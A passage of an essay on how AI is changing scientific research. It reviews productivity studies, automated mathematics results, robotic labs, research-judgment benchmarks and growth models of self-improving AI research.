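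The reported time savings don't settle that worry, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and the survey had no comparison group. Respondents also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spending a good deal of time checking AI output. Faster reading and writing is useful, but it doesn't shorten experiments. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

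Anthropic's estimates are much higher. Its economists analyzed 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article about the study, they estimated that current AI could roughly double output in computational fields, and that the gain could eventually reach sixteenfold. In biology and chemistry, laboratory work limits the gain. These are scenarios of what AI could do, whereas Hill and Stein counted papers that biologists had published.

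The study by Toner-Rodgers that Baily and colleagues dropped can't supply the missing measurement. He posted it in November 2024, while he was a doctoral student at MIT. It described 1,018 scientists in the materials laboratory of a large American company, and he reported that randomly chosen teams given an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the work. Early in 2025 a computer scientist raised doubts about it, and MIT began a review. In May, after Toner-Rodgers had left, the university announced that it had no confidence in the origin of the data or in the results, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. His figures shouldn't be used even as a rough estimate. An honest study with a flawed method still contains observations that others can reanalyze, but there is no good reason to think this one contains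 any. The figures' plausibility isn't evidence for them either, since invented figures would also sound plausible.

### Training, causes and the choice of topics

Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning might give scientists the right answer without the understanding that makes it useful. In their example, a network trained on enough X-ray images could quickly find the double helix structure of DNA. But a person with a broad knowledge of biology would probably still be needed to notice that the two matching strands could separate and each serve as a pattern for a new one, which is how living things pass on their genes.

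The example applies best to a network trained only on X-ray images. A language model trained on the biological literature has much of the context that this network lacks. Scientists already use language models for more than prediction. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask ChatGPT what to investigate, though they usually bring their own idea when they work out a specific question. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a chapter also called *AI in Science*, still expect human judgment to remain essential for roughly the next ten years where data are sparse, but they assume this and do not derive it from their model.

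The fear about training has more support. Cockburn and colleagues argued that if AI does the routine work, young scientists may not spend the years it takes to reach the frontier of a field, and the career ladder that supports such training could collapse. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering since 2019. They found no AI writing before 2023, but by 2026 it appeared in 29 percent of dissertations. Graduates who used it were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same program and year. That doesn't show that AI damaged their training, because a student already planning to join a company has less reason to labor over the text.

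Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It*, found that social and behavioral scientists who use generative AI publish substantially more papers, and that the technology lowers barriers for younger researchers and those less fluent in English. Cockburn and colleagues had expected both easier entry and shallower training.

AI may also draw researchers toward the same topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, trained a language model to recognize AI-assisted work and applied it to 67.9 million papers in six fields. Scientists who adopted AI published 67 percent more papers than others, received about three times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier. The researchers measured breadth with software that places papers on similar subjects close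 together, and found that the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than the other papers. There was also less exchange among the later papers that cited the AI papers.

*Nature* published a revised version in January 2026, based on 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, as Physics World reported. AI papers covered a range of topics about 5 percent smaller, and the exchange among later papers was 22 percent lower. Scientists who used AI now published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, a larger advantage than in the earlier version, according to Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026). They still became team leaders sooner, but their lead had shrunk to less than a year and a half. The estimates changed so much between versions that they must depend heavily on the choice of papers and methods. They also can't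 separate the effect of AI from the effects of ambition or money, since a well-funded scientist is more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot.

The narrowing is harder to explain by the ambition of individual scientists, but there are other possible explanations. AI needs data, so scientists adopt it first in data-rich subjects, which may already have been narrower. And if AI papers add to the literature rather than replace other work, they can cluster without narrowing science as a whole.

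Protein research is a counterexample. Hill and Stein found that biologists spread out to neglected proteins, and Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used the same AlphaFold2 release to argue that AI can widen the frontier. AlphaFold2 provided information about proteins that nobody had studied. By contrast, a ranking based on past results tends to favor candidates that resemble past successes. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues (2023), researchers can counter this by deliberately running tests with a lower chance of success in thinly explored areas, because the results improve later predictions. A laboratory under pressure to publish has little reason to do so, and scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a tilt toward safer questions.

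### Who holds the data

The algorithms of deep learning were public when Cockburn and colleagues wrote, but much of the data was not. They explained how this could give one company a lasting lead. A company that enters a field early collects data, which improves its predictions. Better predictions bring more customers or more successful experiments, which produce more data. A rival with the same algorithm can't catch up, even if the leader holds no patent. Companies then race to build separate collections, and each makes worse predictions than it could with everyone's data combined.

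Mitchell (2019), in *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"*, compares the technology to a hammer that both needs and makes nails, which stand for data. Google's search engine attracted users because it was better, and their searches then helped keep it ahead. Compulsory data sharing is a difficult remedy because it lets rivals use the technology too, but gives the first company less reason to start using it. Sharing can also violate the privacy of the people the data describe.

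His doubt about whether AI serves invention or imitation makes it similarly unclear how strong patent protection should be. If AI mainly makes inventing cheaper, inventors usually need less protection, but if it mainly makes copying cheaper, they need more. Patent law also requires that an invention not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and it is unclear how to apply that standard when a machine invents.

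AlphaFold2 is the strongest argument for shared data. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which biologists have contributed some 130,000 different protein structures since the 1970s, so DeepMind had no data that its rivals lacked. When DeepMind at first withheld the code for a later version, AlphaFold 3, in 2024, other groups built comparable models within months. One of them, Boltz, published its model for anyone to use and later became a company that, Dogum reports, raised $110 million in 2026. But at $100,000 a structure, the experiments behind the archive would have cost about $13 billion. Governments paid for much of this work, and journals required authors to deposit their results, which avoided the incentive problem Mitchell raises. A law that merely ordered companies to share would not produce data on this scale.

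Drug discovery also depends on data about which molecules bind to which proteins, and Cockburn and colleagues' fear looks better founded there. Hill and Stein point out that drug companies run many binding tests and often don't publish the results. A start-up that can download every known protein structure may therefore still have no access to its competitors' failed experiments.

Since 2019, computing power and access to the most capable models have become a second source of advantage. Codreanu and colleagues cite the worry that high computing costs will widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) lists scientists' access to AI agents among the problems that governments need to address. Computing power may well be scarcer than data for a company that wants to train a leading general model, but not for most laboratories, which can rent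 a trained one. Cockburn and colleagues found almost no market for such services in 2019, but nearly half of the scientists in the Google survey now use AI every day.

A company that rents a general model risks depending on a competitor. The owner of the best general model has an advantage in every field that uses it, whereas the best data on crop diseases gives a company an advantage only in that field. Dogum reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both moved into biotechnology in 2026, so a drug company may now be renting its research tools from a competitor.

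## From a researcher's tool to automated research

In 2018 Cockburn and colleagues assumed that people would stay in charge of research. Deep learning then solved narrow problems, such as ranking molecules, and only after people had planned the work in detail. By late 2026 AI systems were carrying out long stretches of research with little direction, and in mathematics they sometimes did everything except choose the question. Unlike hybrid breeding, an AI system that does research can help to improve itself.

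### Why mathematics moved first

In the 3-SAT problem, a formula lists many short conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition involves three variables ("x is true, or y is false, or z is true"), and the task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies them all. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Faster methods existed, but many computer scientists believed that the worst-case time would always grow exponentially with n. This belief was called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The consultant John Cook reported its refutation in a post titled *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026).

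*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16, 2026, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) along the way with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then helped to improve the presentation. In the new running time, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, the number of variables, as n grows, which the exponential time hypothesis had ruled out. The proof has also been written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI reported a similar result from its own model at the same time. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". The result is certainly correct, but it raises the worry Cockburn and colleagues had about answers that arrive without understanding.

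Another Claude result shows the search itself more clearly. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In Evenson and Kislev's terms, these were 650 bad draws, and they cost almost nothing. At Sumner's request, Claude made a second attempt. Over some 36 hours it directed roughly 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks. It found a new lower bound in the theory of those zeros but did not prove the hypothesis.

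Automated research came to mathematics before chemistry because mathematics better fits the conditions under which AI does well. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, lists three: too many possibilities to search one by one, a clear objective, and enough data or a way to simulate them. Mathematics meets all three. A program like Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so an AI system can discard thousands of failed attempts without human review and train on the ones that pass. Chemists have to check their ideas with experiments, which cost money and can give misleading results.

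A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran into this difficulty. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). Software trained on published recipes proposed a way to make each target compound. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and took an X-ray pattern of the product. Other software analyzed the pattern and suggested a new recipe if too little of the target had formed. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days.

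In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalyzed A-Lab's X-ray patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random, which the software had mistaken for new, ordered compounds. The robots had mixed and heated the ingredients well enough, but the system failed at checking the results, the step that Lean performs for mathematicians. Better software may since have made this step more reliable, but chemists still have no check as easy or conclusive as a formal proof.

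### Judging which research to do

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure how well AI models judge which experiments are worth running, separately from how well they program. They set eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

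Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the standard for some problems is based on only two human attempts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way, doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

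TasteVal gives models ready-made problems with quick feedback. Models do worse when they have to judge which problems deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance and about 77 percent for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The AI agents were better at finding a promising direction than at turning it into a concrete approach, and overall they did much worse than people. Both tests treat human choices as correct, so they would also mark down a good idea that everyone else had missed.

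### A method that improves itself

Economists describe the difference between a better tool and an automated researcher with a knowledge production function:

dA/dt = αR^σA^φ

*A* is the stock of useful knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which new knowledge arrives. *R* is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The exponent *σ* (sigma) measures how much extra effort helps. When σ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the new knowledge. When it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, perhaps because two teams make the same discovery. The exponent *φ* (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. A positive φ means that earlier ideas make new ones easier to find, and a negative φ means that new ideas are harder to find because the easy ones have already been found. *α* (alpha) is the quality of the research method, so a new method of invention raises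 α.

The effect of a higher α depends on φ. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, αR^σA^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, a larger A lowers the growth rate, so research effort has to keep rising to hold it steady. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that φ is about −2 for the American economy as a whole.

With that value, if rising research effort has kept knowledge growing by 2 percent a year and deep learning then raises α tenfold, growth jumps to 20 percent, then falls to 6 percent after five years and 2.5 percent after 25. By then the stock of knowledge is twice what it would have been. It eventually levels off at about 2.15 times what it would have been, the cube root of ten, and growth returns to 2 percent. A tenfold better method of invention would thus bring a very large but one-time gain in knowledge.

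The result can change completely if AI does the research itself. Suppose that better knowledge produces better AI researchers, so that R is proportional to A. The right-hand side of the equation then contains A^(σ+φ), and the result depends on the size of σ + φ. Growth still slows down if the sum is less than 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is more than 1, because each advance then speeds up the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty. With σ + φ = 1.5 and initial growth of 20 percent a year, the growth rate doubles whenever knowledge quadruples, and knowledge in the model becomes infinite after ten years. In reality, some limit that the equation leaves out would take over first.

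Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analyze this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter in the same 2019 volume as Cockburn and colleagues' chapter. They distinguish growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date from growth that becomes infinite by a particular date. When machines do all the research and σ is 1, any φ above zero produces the second kind. They also include a feedback loop in which better technology raises output and the extra output buys more machines to do research. R can then grow faster than A, and an explosion becomes possible at a lower φ.

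Bloom and colleagues' estimates suggest that the result depends heavily on the field. With φ at −2 and σ at 1, φ + σ is −1, so self-improving AI researchers would not accelerate the growth of general knowledge unless their numbers grew much faster than knowledge did. For computer chips, the same study implies a φ of about 0.8, which puts the sum well above 1. In the model, a chip industry that turned every improvement into a proportional increase in research effort could take off while the rest of the economy did not.

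But Aghion and colleagues also show why steady progress in automation need not cause explosive growth. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the result can be ordinary, constant growth, because the tasks that people still do limit overall progress.

### The slowest step

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and AI speeds up 80 of them a hundredfold but does nothing for the other 20. The project now takes 20.8 weeks, a speedup of about 4.8 times. Even infinitely fast AI would only raise the speedup to 5. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If the 20 weeks consist of growing cells or waiting for a drug to take effect, more intelligence won't shorten them much.

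Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, made the argument more realistic by letting laboratories move money from fast tasks to slow ones. This is the same Benjamin Jones who wrote with Aghion. His model includes a number, θ, for how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another. At 1 it can do so completely. At −1, his main case, the slow tasks dominate, much as in Amdahl's law. Jones assumes that a third of research spending currently goes on things other than labor and considers AI of unlimited ability:

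| What the AI does | Progress per dollar rises |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks that machines do now | 2.25 times |
| Those tasks and 25 percent of the human ones | 4 times |
| Those tasks and 90 percent of the human ones | 225 times |

A tenfold gain requires AI to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, no matter how well it performs those tasks. Jones concludes that the breadth of automation matters more than how intelligent the AI is, and that fields will differ enormously. Thinking is nearly all of the work in pure mathematics, but not in particle physics or drug development.

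The value θ = −1 comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study measured how the strengths of different people combine, which may not carry over to people and machines. As further support, Jones notes that his computer takes a minute to solve a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. According to Jones, Bronwyn Hall found the same in particle physics in her *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"* (2025). Computers transformed important tasks there, but people kept a large share of the work, partly because new tools create new human tasks. These examples are persuasive for tools with a fixed function, but less so for AI that can also learn the new tasks.

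The best measurements of a bottleneck come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and finished releases by 30 percent. People still had to review the code and decide what to release. In four app stores, the number of new apps generally increased, but their total use did not.

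Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are even harder to substitute for each other than Jones assumes. Their estimate corresponds to a θ of −3, which would lower the 2.25 in Jones's table to about 1.7. But it mostly covers public code and reflects one moment in a fast-changing industry. If companies come to trust AI to review code as well as write it, the bottleneck will move, and this estimate won't predict what happens afterward.

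### AI research on AI

AI research has fewer slow steps than biology because the experiments run on computers and many results are easy to score. It is also the field where R in the equation most plausibly depends on A, since a better model can help build the next one. Late in 2026, the leading companies published data that bear on whether this feedback loop had begun.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted a trend to 13 of the models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and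 Denain, 2026) reported that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February on, or seven times as fast.

The bend in the curve may have a more ordinary explanation than the start of self-improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If OpenAI fixed the problem, then applied its accumulated human research and used computing power it had been unable to exploit, the curve would bend in the same way. gw treats this as the default explanation, and the curve doesn't rule it out. Pachocki also places the big change in the future. He thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could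 conceivably come as soon as 2027.

The break is also absent from two broad indices of what models can do, which stayed on their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

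Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically guessed. The importance of algorithms makes a feedback loop more plausible, because AI can improve them without waiting for new chip factories. Yet he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since testing each new algorithm requires it. In the equation, R includes both researchers and computers, and a million AI researchers would soon be waiting to use the same machines.

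Jaffe and Sherburn's results matter most here because a model that needs half as many hours of computing per result gets around part of the shortage. When they put their trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the probability that better research judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the forecast date for superintelligence became a year and a half earlier, in late 2028. These forecasts depend on efficiency on eight tidy problems carrying over to the messier work of a leading laboratory and continuing to double at the recent rate. Those are strong assumptions, since final scores have improved no faster than before.

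### Research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research institute Epoch AI, argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that economists and AI companies pay too much attention to research, and that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. Jones estimates that research makes up roughly 3 percent of the economy, while wages account for more than half. In official growth accounts, business research explains only a small part of the rise in American productivity, and investment in equipment explains much more. Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be automated early. Scientists handle equipment, manage projects and persuade people, so an AI that could replace them entirely could replace most other workers too. Both men soon helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work in general.

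The growth accounts are the weakest part of this case. They mainly record what research earns for the firm that pays for it, but much of the benefit goes to competitors and customers. When Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers included those benefits in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), they found it hard to get a return below $4 per dollar spent. The accounts also separate research from equipment too sharply. Companies need research to produce new kinds of machines to invest in, because buying more of the same machines brings smaller and smaller gains.

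Small changes in the growth rate also make a large difference over time. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people would be about 50 times richer after 150 years, instead of about 15 times. But in his own model, the boost from a single improvement in AI fades when φ is below 1, so AI would have to keep improving for growth to stay at 2.6 percent.

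Erdil and Barnett's point about the breadth of a scientist's job is harder to rebut for biology or chemistry, and A-Lab supports it. It applies much less to mathematics and AI research, where the work already happens on a computer. Those who expect runaway progress in AI software rely on this exception. They argue that AI could speed up AI research long before it could run a laboratory or a building site, and that the resulting systems could then learn the other jobs sooner.

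New ideas also have to reach the people who would use them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argues that barriers to implementation will remain even if AI scientists flood the economy with ideas. Hybrid corn faced such a barrier in the South. Broad automation and automated research support each other here, because AI that can also build, test and adapt new products makes each discovery more valuable.
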